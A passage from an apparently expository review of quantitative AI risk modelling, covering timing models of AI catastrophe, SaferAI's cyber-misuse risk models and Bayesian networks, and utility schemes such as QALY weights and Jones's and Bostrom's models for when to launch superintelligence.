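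That fall is only partly good news, because the chance of an AI catastrophe also falls when other dangers increase. If the hazard of other catastrophes rose from 0.2% to 2% a year, the chance of an AI catastrophe would drop again, from 21% to 16%, while the chance of a catastrophe of either kind would rise from 25% to 48%. Froolow acknowledges that quite a lot of the probability removed from AI in his model went to other bad outcomes. A decision model therefore needs the probability of every outcome, including those not caused by AI.

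He acknowledges the model's limits. In the model, alignment arrives in one step and removes all the danger from AI, but in reality it might come gradually or only in part. Research might also depend more on money or expertise than on time, and governments might change its funding as the danger became clearer. Some survey questions were ambiguous. Respondents who gave no date for alignment counted as thinking it impossible, which may not be what they meant.

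Froolow does not claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. Carlsmith wanted to know whether the risk was serious, and a rough answer was enough for that. Dates matter more when deciding whether to delay advanced AI. When Froolow moved the assumed date of its invention from 2024 to 2070, the modelled risk of an out-of-control catastrophe roughly halved. He cautions that the model may not be good enough to estimate the value of a one-year delay. Its 6.7% result is also more useful as evidence that structure matters than as a forecast, because both versions used the same probabilities for Carlsmith's steps.

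Faster progress in AI might bring forward both the danger and the tools for solving alignment, in which case their dates would tend to move together. A modeller who samples the two dates independently will miss this.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to model than an AI takeover because they happen all the time. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyber models using the method of SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. They range from amateurs sending phishing emails to spying by the most capable states. The method has six steps:

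1. The modellers choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. They split each scenario into the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do, as in the formula $F \times P \times H$. For the chance of success, they break the attack into stages.
3. They estimate these inputs for attackers who get no real help from AI, using incident data and an expert's review.
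4. They choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to measure how capable an AI system is. For these models they used Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
5. They ask experts what each input would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the attackers' AI system could do.
6. They combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

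The stages in the second step come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that groups them under 14 aims, such as gaining access or stealing data. Most stages are required for the attack to succeed, so the model multiplies their probabilities of success. For stages that have alternatives, the calculation depends on whether an attacker can try more than one.

Suppose attackers can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If they can try both, independently, at least one works with probability

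$$1-(1-0.3)(1-0.2)=44\%$$

If attackers can try only one way in, and half choose each, their chance of getting in is the average of the two, 25%. They must then reach the important files (50%) and lock them (80%). Assuming that attackers can try only one way in, rather than both, therefore lowers the whole attack's chance of success from 17.6% to 10%.

Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that the rule for alternatives normally includes a "leak" term for routes the modellers left out. They set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. In the example, if attackers could also try unlisted routes that worked 10% of the time, their chance of getting in would rise from 44% to about 50%.

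### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the AI systems of the time than when they had no useful AI. Murray and colleagues found no single cause of the increase. AI sometimes increased the number of attackers or attempts, and sometimes the chance of success or the damage. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at present.

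The increase in seven of the nine scenarios is also weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the modellers chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but it made a high share of increases likely.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios, discussed them, and revised them. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The team also used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates for all nine scenarios. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts. For quantities, the models often predicted a much smaller effect from AI, and their estimates were less uncertain.

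The methodology paper describes a small test of the human review. Murray and colleagues changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that experts can spot a wrong number, but the test involved only one expert and didn't check whether he would notice a missing event.

The model treats each stage of an attack as either succeeding or failing, so it cannot represent an attacker who steals only half the files. Attackers may use the same method several times, or use methods in a different order from the catalogue, but Murray and colleagues ask for one combined probability for each aim. Phishing depends on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests, so the phishing estimates are based on experts' guesses about what else an AI system that can solve hacking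 problems could do.

Very large losses are another weak point. The experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty about the average damage, not how far the worst attack might exceed that average. Murray and colleagues say this omission probably understates total risk when a few attacks cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. A regulator interested in billion-dollar events would need that separate model.

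### When events share a cause

Most of these models also have trouble with events that tend to happen together. Suppose half of all hacking groups are skilled. A skilled group has a 90% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 90% chance of reaching the important files. For an unskilled group, both chances are 10%.

Averaged over all groups, each stage has a 50% chance. A modeller who treats the stages as independent would conclude that 25% of attacks succeed at both. The correct figure is much higher:

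$$0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2=41\%$$

Assuming independence has the opposite effect when one success is enough. If the two stages were instead two separate ways of getting in, with the same probabilities, assuming independence would give a 75% chance that at least one worked. The correct figure is 59%, because the groups that fail at one usually fail at the other too. When events tend to occur together, treating them as independent understates the chance that all of them happen and overstates the chance that at least one does.

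Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking experts for the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, a group that has already got in is probably skilled, so its chance of reaching the files is 82%, and the chance of both stages succeeding is again 41% (50% times 82%). This works only if the experts remember to adjust their answers for the earlier successes. The method assumes that alternative routes are independent if they share no stages.

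It also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes attacks easier. If it does, there are 200 attempts a year, each with a 4% chance of success. If it doesn't, there are 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successful attacks a year is the average of 8 and 1, which is 4.5. Multiplying the average number of attempts (150) by the average chance of success (2.5%) gives only 3.75.

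The simulation keeps one kind of link between inputs, because each run takes all of them from a single expert. If that expert expects AI to help attackers in every way, every input in the run is pessimistic. This captures differences between experts, but not links between events that an expert may have overlooked.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network deals with a shared cause by including it in the model. Each uncertain thing is a "node" with a list of possible states, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. For each node, a table gives the probability of every state for every combination of states of its "parents", the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The probability of any full set of states $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is then

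$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

In the hacking example, "skill" would be a node with arrows to "gets in" and "reaches the files". The network can also work backwards from evidence. Before an attack, the chance that a group is skilled is 50%. After an analyst learns that the group got in, that chance rises to 90% (0.45/0.50), and the network automatically updates the chance that the group will reach the files to 82%.

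SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks. Jackson and colleagues propose larger ones for a different purpose, estimating the probability that an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. Their nodes might include how convincing AI-written phishing emails are, how easily criminals can get suitable AI tools, and how well email filters work. The final node would have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", each with a probability.

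The inputs would come from benchmarks, deliberate attempts to misuse AI systems, reports of real attacks, and experts. One way to combine them is to treat an expert's estimate as if it came from imaginary cases. Suppose an expert thinks 30% of attacks of a certain kind succeed, and the modeller gives her opinion the weight of 20 cases, so that it counts as 6 successes in 20. If 20 out of 40 real attacks then succeed, the new estimate is 26 out of 60, or 43%. A more confident expert's estimate would count as more imaginary cases, so it would take more real evidence to move it.

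Users of the network can change one node at a time to see which most affects the final probabilities. They can also assume that the threshold has been crossed and work backwards to the most likely causes, or test a new defence in the model before anyone pays for it. These uses may be more valuable than the final probabilities themselves, because they can identify something that a developer or regulator could change.

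Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show where evidence might come from. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked links in emails from a fully automated system, the same rate as for emails from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. This is fairly direct evidence about how persuasive AI-written emails can be. They also cite a 311% rise in recorded phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. This is much weaker evidence about AI, because part of that period came before criminals had easy access to good language models, and many other things changed during it.

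The proposal's sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which Jackson and colleagues accept keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in company thresholds. They argue that breaking the statement into measurable nodes removes the vagueness, but someone must still decide which combinations of those nodes count as "dramatic".

Large networks need many probabilities. A node with three states and four parents, each also with three states, has 81 rows in its table and needs 162 probabilities. With six such parents, it needs 1,458. Few of these would come from data, so most would be experts' guesses about specific combinations of circumstances. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. Even those need regular upkeep, including checks on whether the nodes and arrows are still right.

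### Too many links and too few scenarios

The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling had doubts about modelling every link between every pair of inputs. A model with $n$ parameters has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 parameters give 10 pairs, 10 give 45, and 20 give 190.

Most current models assume that their parameters are independent. In their account of the workshop, Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. But modelling a dependence requires an estimate of its strength, and if nobody knows how strong it is, the estimate may add more uncertainty than it removes. This is a good reason to keep models small, and to add a shared cause, such as attackers' skill, where it explains many dependences at once. A modeller who assumes independence can at least test the opposite extreme, in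 which the events always happen together, and report whether the conclusion changes.

Most current models are also static, meaning that they describe one kind of attack against one fixed set of defences, whereas real defenders respond to attacks. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of causing $1 million in damage. A static model gives an expected damage of $20 million. If the defenders fix the main weakness after three months and the chance of success falls to 5%, the expected damage is only $8.75 million. Attackers may then find another weakness, which would raise the expected damage again.

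An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent attackers and defenders responding to each other in a loop, because following its arrows can never lead back to the same node. A modeller can get around this by copying each node for every month, but ten nodes then become 120 in a year. Frequently rebuilding a static model is simpler, and probably sensible for forecasts of a year or less, but workshop participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep its models up to date. Static models suit decisions such as a ten-year pause less well, because other countries and companies would have plenty of time to react.

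Coverage may be the most serious limitation. The attackers, targets and attack types in SaferAI's methodology paper allow 560 combinations, and the team modelled nine scenarios. They had good reasons to leave out many combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems. But they favoured attacks that have been common in the past, which makes it easier to miss something new, such as an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative. Good coverage is also easier to achieve in cybersecurity than for loss of control, where nobody has compiled an equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK. And there is no objective test for whether a list of scenarios is long enough.

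For this reason, the workshop report suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, meaning that the true risk is at least as high as the estimate. This reading is useful, but it holds only if the modellers haven't overestimated the risk from the scenarios they included. SaferAI's models, for example, assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, with no working safeguards. That could make the estimates for those nine scenarios too high, even though the models leave out hundreds of other combinations.

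Jackson and colleagues consider a genuine lower bound on expected damage adequate for choosing which defences to fund first, but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe. If a regulator will tolerate $5 billion of expected damage a year and the modelled scenarios add up to $7 billion, the regulator has a reason to refuse approval. A total of $3 billion wouldn't be enough reason to approve, because scenarios missing from the model could raise the total above $5 billion.

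## Utility scheme: how outcomes are valued and added up

Two models with the same probabilities can imply different launch dates if they value the outcomes differently. A sound utility scheme values every outcome in the model on a single scale and specifies how to add those values across people and over time. Without a single scale, a modeller who counts cyberattack damage in dollars and pandemic deaths in lives can't rank a strategy that reduces one and increases the other. The modeller should also show the result under rival schemes, because no experiment can establish which scheme is right.

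### How health economists set QALY weights

Most QALY weights in Britain come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers five aspects of a person's health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version rates each on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states of health. A "value set" converts each state into a weight, with 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead.

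The weights come from interviews with the public. In a time trade-off, the interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a given health state, followed by death, and then asks how many years in full health would be just as good. If she says seven, the state's weight is 0.7. In a standard gamble, she chooses between staying in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills her at once. If the highest risk of death she would accept is 30%, the weight is again 0.7. The two methods often give different weights, because answers to the gamble also depend on how she feels about taking risks.

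Some states seem worse than death, so that she would prefer to die now than spend ten years in one. The interviewer then puts ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be just as good. If her answer is $x$ and the weight of the bad state is $w$, then

$$10+10w=x,\quad\text{so}\quad w=\frac{x-10}{10}$$

An answer of four years gives a weight of −0.6. The lowest possible weight is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones.

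Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, applied this combined method to 102 states. According to ISPOR's short summary of the study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 1,200 adults each valued ten states, and the researchers estimated the complete set with a statistical model. The worst state has a weight of −0.567.

The choice of value set can change a result considerably. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes what happened when researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new weights instead of a set based on interviews from the early 1990s. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For medicines that improved life with other conditions but didn't extend it, the cost rose by a median of 59%. The likely reason is that the new set gives many states of illness higher weights, so extending a sick person's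 life counts for more and relieving the illness counts for less. (NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a page from the British drug industry's trade association.)

### Asking about a life of 1,400 years

An interviewer could present Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching as a standard gamble, offering people either 40 more years of life for certain or a gamble between 1,400 years and immediate death. Bostrom's model adds up years of life, which implies that people would take the gamble if the chance of getting 1,400 years were anything above 3%. Most people would probably demand a much higher chance.

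Their answers are hard to interpret, however, because nobody knows what a fifth century of life would be like, or whether friendships and interests would last that long. People in the ordinary survey have at least lived for ten years and know what pain is like.

There is also nobody to check the answers against, and such checks can reveal errors. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That implies a weight of at least 0.92 for life in their current health. People who answered on the patients' behalf thought the patients would give up more, and the researchers could discover this mistake only because they could ask the patients.

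The time trade-off also assumes that the exchange rate between healthy and unhealthy years stays the same however long a life is. Surveys about ten-year periods can't show whether that holds over centuries. A modeller therefore has to assume a value for very long lives and should test other assumptions.

### Consumption against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from economic growth instead of longer life. A planner who cares equally about everyone decides how many years, $T$, to run a powerful AI system. The system makes consumption per person grow at rate $g$, but brings a yearly risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses $T$ to maximise

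$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

Here $u(c)$ is the yearly utility of consuming $c$, and the utility of being dead is zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice.

One more year of AI brings a chance $\delta$ of losing $u(c)$, and it raises consumption by a fraction $g$, which is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$. The planner should stop when the loss equals the gain:

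$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. If $g$ is 10% and $\delta$ is 1%, the right side is 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption instead of six.

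How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma\neq1),\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\log c\quad(\gamma=1)$$

The curvature parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast each extra dollar becomes less valuable. The constant $\bar u$ makes living better than dying, and Jones chooses it so that the value of a year of life today is 6.

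With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life at consumption $c$ is $6+\log c$, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold. With $\gamma=2$, the value is $7c-1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

| Curvature | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$ (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
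| $\gamma=2$ | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| $\gamma=3$ | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, below 6, so the planner should not start the AI under any of the three schemes. Jones says both risk figures are made up for illustration.

He also points out that poorer people have more to gain. With $\gamma=2$, the same formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her own consumption. She would want to start the AI even at a yearly risk of 2%, though the average American would not.

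### Unlimited consumption and longer life

A second model in the same paper has a single choice, whether to adopt AI at a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for three possible rewards.

| Curvature | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
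|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1.01$ (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| $\gamma=2$ | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| $\gamma=3$ | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption justifies so little risk in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling there. With $\gamma=2$, yearly utility is $7-1/c$, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But people would also get richer without AI and approach the same ceiling more slowly. With Jones's discounting and death rates, that halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

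The ceiling limits the value of each year of life but not the number of years, so living longer can still add value. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With $\gamma=2$, this would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did not raise growth. Jones explains that deaths avoided and deaths in a catastrophe are "in the same units", whereas consumption has to be converted through the curved utility function.

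Giving more weight to the future can push the result either way. When Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. (Part of that rise comes from the larger population that results when fewer people die.)

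Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, try values of the curvature parameter from 0.7 to 2. They find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might do better to give up on transformative AI if the risk can't be removed. They find the gamble can be worthwhile only if utility has no ceiling. Their gains come from faster growth, though, and Jones's last column, where the acceptable risk is almost the same for $\gamma=2$ and $\gamma=3$, suggests that longer life could change the answer. Anyone who already accepts a ceiling on utility would therefore learn more from studying whether AI will extend life than from estimating $\gamma$ more precisely.

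### Discounting future years

Bostrom values years of life directly and adds refinements to his timing model one at a time. He starts with a discount rate of 3%, which represents only a preference for having good things sooner, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before they arrive.

With a yearly death rate $m$ and a discount rate $\rho$, a life is worth $1/(m+\rho)$ discounted years. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years that people have without superintelligence are worth about 18 discounted years, and the 1,400 years they have with it are worth about 33. The long life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

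Discounting alone also delays the best launch date. The rule becomes

$$p^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0+\rho}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the death rates before and after launch, and $k$ is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk today and $k=0.1$, the launch threshold falls from 19% to 16% and the wait grows from 9.5 years to 11.6.

### A better life after launch

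If life after a successful launch is better as well as longer, people have a reason to hurry. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of life before and after launch. Bostrom's formula can be written as

$$p^{*}=\frac{m_0+\rho-\dfrac{q_0}{q_1}(m_1+\rho)}{k+m_0+\rho}$$

The table gives the best wait in years for the same example.

| Quality of life after launch | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
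|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.5 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Twice as good | 9.3 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the top row and shortens it in the other two. If success brings only extra years, most of the benefit lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks it, while the years that a failed launch would destroy are close and keep most of their value. If success also makes every year better, the improvement begins on launch day, so a person who discounts the future wants to launch sooner.

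The effect of discounting changes direction when

$$\frac{q_1}{q_0}=1+\frac{m_0-m_1}{k}$$

If safety progresses at a rate of $k=0.1$, discounting favours an earlier launch when life afterwards is at least 24% better. At a slower rate of $k=0.01$, life must be about 3.4 times as good. A modeller therefore can't call a discount rate "cautious" without stating what she assumes about the quality of life after launch.

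Bostrom notes that even an infinitely good life after launch would not justify launching at every level of risk, because people would still want to improve their chance of reaching it. In this example, with a 3% discount rate, they should wait at least 3.4 years, however good that life would be.

### Diminishing value of extra years

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though their life expectancy would be the same. Bostrom represents this reluctance by raising each person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by only 1.67, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning. This adjustment delays the launch, by 1.7 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

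The power 0.74 corresponds to a curvature of 0.26. This curvature applies to a whole life, so it is not comparable with Jones's 2 or 3, which applies to consumption in a single year. The 0.26 comes from studies of how people value lives of ordinary length, so extending it to 1,400 years is a guess. Bostrom also tries a different type of curve, which gives broadly similar dates in the cases he examines but can lead to much more caution when the discount rate is low and life after launch is very good.

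The next table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching. The probabilities and life expectancies are the same in every row.

| Utility scheme | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Years of life added up | 97% |
| Diminishing value of extra years only | 93% |
| 3% discounting only | 44% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 72% |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good, diminishing value | 61% |

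A reader who saw only the top row would not know that an ordinary discount rate more than halves the figure.

### Priority to the worse off

The schemes above give a benefit the same weight whoever receives it. A prioritarian scheme gives more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. NICE similarly multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease is severe enough.

In the earlier example, a 20-year-old with 60 years left and an 80-year-old with 9 would each gain 20 years from a successful launch. If we add up their years with equal weight, a launch is worthwhile at any risk below 37%. If the older person's years count 1.7 times as much, the limit rises to 42%, because she has fewer years to lose.

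Bostrom argues that priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch. Poor and sick people have less to lose, and old or sick people are less able to wait for better odds. He does not calculate by how much the date would move. The direction also depends on how a modeller decides who is badly off:

- If people with few years left are badly off, old people count for more and the launch moves earlier.
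- If people who have lived few years so far are badly off, young people count for more, which pulls towards a later launch.
- If people with short total lifespans are badly off, the launch probably moves earlier in rich countries, where people around 80 have the shortest expected totals. The effect in poor countries is unclear because of high infant mortality.
- If a life is "full" at about 70 and further years add little, the launch moves later. Young people could lose decades that count, while everyone gains less from success.

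Bostrom rejects the last view. He thinks it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. This is a reasonable objection to applying the view to a healthy 90-year-old, but it doesn't show that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. A modeller can represent that doubt by having the value of additional years diminish, without assuming a cut-off at 70.

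### A risk to everyone or certain death for some

A sum of life years assigns the same expected value to two very different launches. One kills everybody with probability $R$ and otherwise gives everyone a long life of $L$ years. The other is certain to kill a randomly chosen share $R$ of the population and gives everyone else the same long life. With $N$ people, the expected total is $(1-R)NL$ in both cases.

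Bostrom accepts in a footnote that the probability of doom could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In the basic timing example, this makes launching at a 19% risk of killing everyone as good as a launch that is certain to kill about 1.5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. A reader of the paper's forum version objected that almost everyone would find the certain deaths horrifying, and that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble even worse, because it might leave no survivors.

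The refinements above don't remove the problem. Diminishing value applies to each person's own life, and each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, so the expected value of each life is the same, as is the sum. Priority to the worse off also makes no difference if it means giving extra weight to people whose lives turn out badly, because the expected number of such people is the same.

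A scheme that gives weight to equality ranks the gamble above the launch that is certain to kill some people. The gamble leaves everyone alive or everyone dead, so outcomes are equal, while the other launch leaves some people with 1,400 years and others with none. Growiec and Prettner describe an extreme version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, that counts only the worst-off person. With $R$ at 50%, that person has an even chance of a long life under the gamble and no chance under the other launch.

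A scheme ranks the certain deaths above the gamble only if it applies diminishing value to humanity's total instead of to each life separately. For example, a planner might take the square root of the total, scaled so that everyone living counts as 1. The gamble, a 50% chance of extinction, is then worth 0.5, and the certain death of half the population is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Losing half of humanity for certain would be as bad as a risk of extinction of about 29%.

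This solution can make the planner overrule every person she is supposed to represent, which some people will think worse than the original problem. Suppose everyone were offered a single coin toss that either kills them all or triples their remaining years. People who simply add up years would all accept, because their life expectancy would rise by half. The planner would refuse, because half of $\sqrt3$ is about 0.87, which is less than 1.

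Jones concedes in his conclusion that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction. He adds that many people are more averse to the risk of extinction, and that allowing for this could lead to more caution. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary reason for this aversion, which is that a family or species can recover from scattered deaths by having children, but not from the death of everyone. They suggest that a higher discount rate can stand in for the aversion. This is doubtful, because a higher discount rate also makes a planner give less weight to an extinction that comes late.

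Bostrom replied to the forum reader that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, but doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between actively killing people and allowing technology to continue, even if the numbers were the same. Finally, he pointed out that certain death for some people would make outcomes very unequal, and many people care about inequality.

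The reply about life expectancy is correct, so the model alone cannot justify a launch. The distinction between killing and allowing death is weaker, because the deaths in the comparison could be a known side effect of the launch instead of deliberate killings, and most people would still object to a product that was certain to kill a fifth of humanity. Equality does count in favour of the gamble, but few people would take comfort from it if it meant that everyone died.

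### Extinction and outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom and Jones both give death a value of zero and count only the future years of the people who die as the loss from extinction. A modeller who thinks the end of humanity is bad in itself has to add a separate term for it, such as the extra years used earlier to represent people's wish for humanity to survive.

Zero is also the lowest value in both models, so neither can rate any outcome, including a failed launch that leaves people alive, as worse than extinction. Bostrom remarks that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the acceptable chance of extinction, plausibly as high as 100%, but this follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

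Suppose a failed launch would instead leave everyone alive for 1,400 years in a state with weight $w$. The highest acceptable chance of failure, compared with never launching, is then

$$y=\frac{1-40/1400}{1-w}$$

At $w=0$, which is no better or worse than death, this is the usual 97%. It falls to 62% at −0.567, the worst weight in the new UK value set, to 49% at −1, and to about 9% at −10. The interviews can't produce a weight of −10, because they never offer more than ten healthy years to give up. A modeller who uses the survey's scale therefore also adopts its lower limit, which comes from the design of the interview rather than from evidence about how bad life can get.

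Growiec and Prettner rule out negative utility by keeping consumption above a subsistence level. Yet the dangers they discuss include physical or mental suffering in a dystopian world ruled by AI. In their calculations, they can count that outcome only as a form of extinction, although some people would consider it far worse.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

An outcome with a very low probability can decide the whole result if its value has no limit. Suppose a modeller comparing launching now with never launching adds a one-in-a-million chance that, if the launch succeeds, everyone lives for a trillion years. That adds a million years to life expectancy after success, so the acceptable risk rises from 97% to 99.996%. Now suppose the modeller also adds a two-in-a-million chance of a trillion years with each year weighted −1. The expected value of launching becomes negative, and the recommendation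 is never to launch, however low the risk. The recommendation therefore depends on the difference between one in a million and two in a million, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish them.

Infinite values make this problem worse. In Jones's model, if $\gamma$ is 1 or less and AI brings infinite consumption, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists have mostly used higher values of $\gamma$. Growiec and Prettner point out that without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, so it ranks above any future in which humanity does. This result depends on humanity staying perfectly safe forever. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year from other causes, humanity would last 1,000 years on average.

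Values can also be infinitely negative. If Bostrom used logarithmic utility for a whole life, zero remaining years would have a value of minus infinity, and people would have to refuse a launch today with a one-in-a-trillion risk, even if they had only a week to live. His curvature of 0.26 avoids this.

Modellers can limit extreme values in several ways, each with a drawback. A ceiling on utility prevents them, but near the ceiling even huge improvements hardly count. With Jones's $\gamma=2$, consuming 100 times as much as today scores 6.99 and unlimited consumption scores 7. Discounting reduces the weight of very long futures, but also that of a disaster two centuries away. A rule to ignore outcomes below some probability is easy to apply, though a modeller could get round it by splitting one outcome into many less probable ones.

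Whichever method the modeller uses, a reviewer can rerun the model without the outcomes whose probability is below some threshold, such as 1%. If the best strategy changes, the modeller should report this next to the main result and defend the probabilities of the removed outcomes.

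## Populations that change during the period modelled

A utility scheme adds up value over a list of people, and in a model of AI policy the decision can change who is on the list. A clinical model usually follows a known group of patients until they die, and the choice of treatment does not change who is in the group. The timing of superintelligence could affect how long everyone lives, how many children people have, and whether there are any later generations. It might also bring digital beings into existence, and some people would count their interests too.

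### Closed cohorts and open populations

Health economists can model either a closed cohort, which contains only the people present at the start and shrinks as they die, or an open population, which people can also join later. O’Mahony, Newall and van Rosmalen (2015), in *Dealing with Time in Health Economic Evaluation*, note that many evaluations simulate a single cohort, often on the unstated assumption that the result holds for other cohorts too. That assumption is reasonable if the cohorts are alike, treating one does not affect another, and nobody expects a large change in prices or technology.

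One cohort isn't enough in at least three situations. First, later patients may differ from today's. For example, girls vaccinated against the virus that causes cervical cancer will gain less from screening than unvaccinated women do. Second, people already partway through the eligible ages when a screening programme begins will receive only the remaining screenings. Third, an intervention can affect people who don't receive it, as when vaccinating children against influenza protects adults.

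All three situations have counterparts in AI policy. People alive at a launch in ten years would face a different risk from people alive at a launch today, old people have less time to wait than young people, and a catastrophe would kill people who had no part in the decision.

The choice of population can decide whether a treatment looks cost-effective. In *Whose costs and benefits?*, Hoyle and Anderson model an invented drug for a disease that gets steadily worse. New patients start the drug at 30 on average, while existing patients are about 56 and more seriously ill. The drug costs £25,000 per QALY for new patients, £94,000 for existing ones, and £57,000 for both groups together over 30 years. NICE's usual limit was then £20,000 to £30,000, so the drug would look cost-effective only if the model left out existing patients.

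Future patients can also look cheaper to treat just because of discounting. Hoyle and Anderson mention that Dutch guidelines discounted costs at 4% a year and benefits at 1.5%. At those rates, a treatment started in 30 years has about half the cost per QALY of the same treatment started today, even if it works equally well.

Heath (2018), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of treatment timing considering the future entry of lower-cost generics*, studied a choice much like whether to deploy AI now or wait. Britain's health service could treat hepatitis C at once with a patented drug, or wait 12 years for a cheaper version while some patients died. Treating at once was better when the population was closed, meaning that it included only the 214,000 people already infected. A closed population counts against waiting because many patients die before the cheaper drug arrives and nobody replaces them.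 When Heath added newly diagnosed patients, waiting became better above about 32,000 new cases a year, which she thought unlikely. She also ranked the options by their average cost per QALY instead of the extra cost of each extra QALY, so the 32,000 figure is best read as an illustration.

### Does the launch date keep receding?

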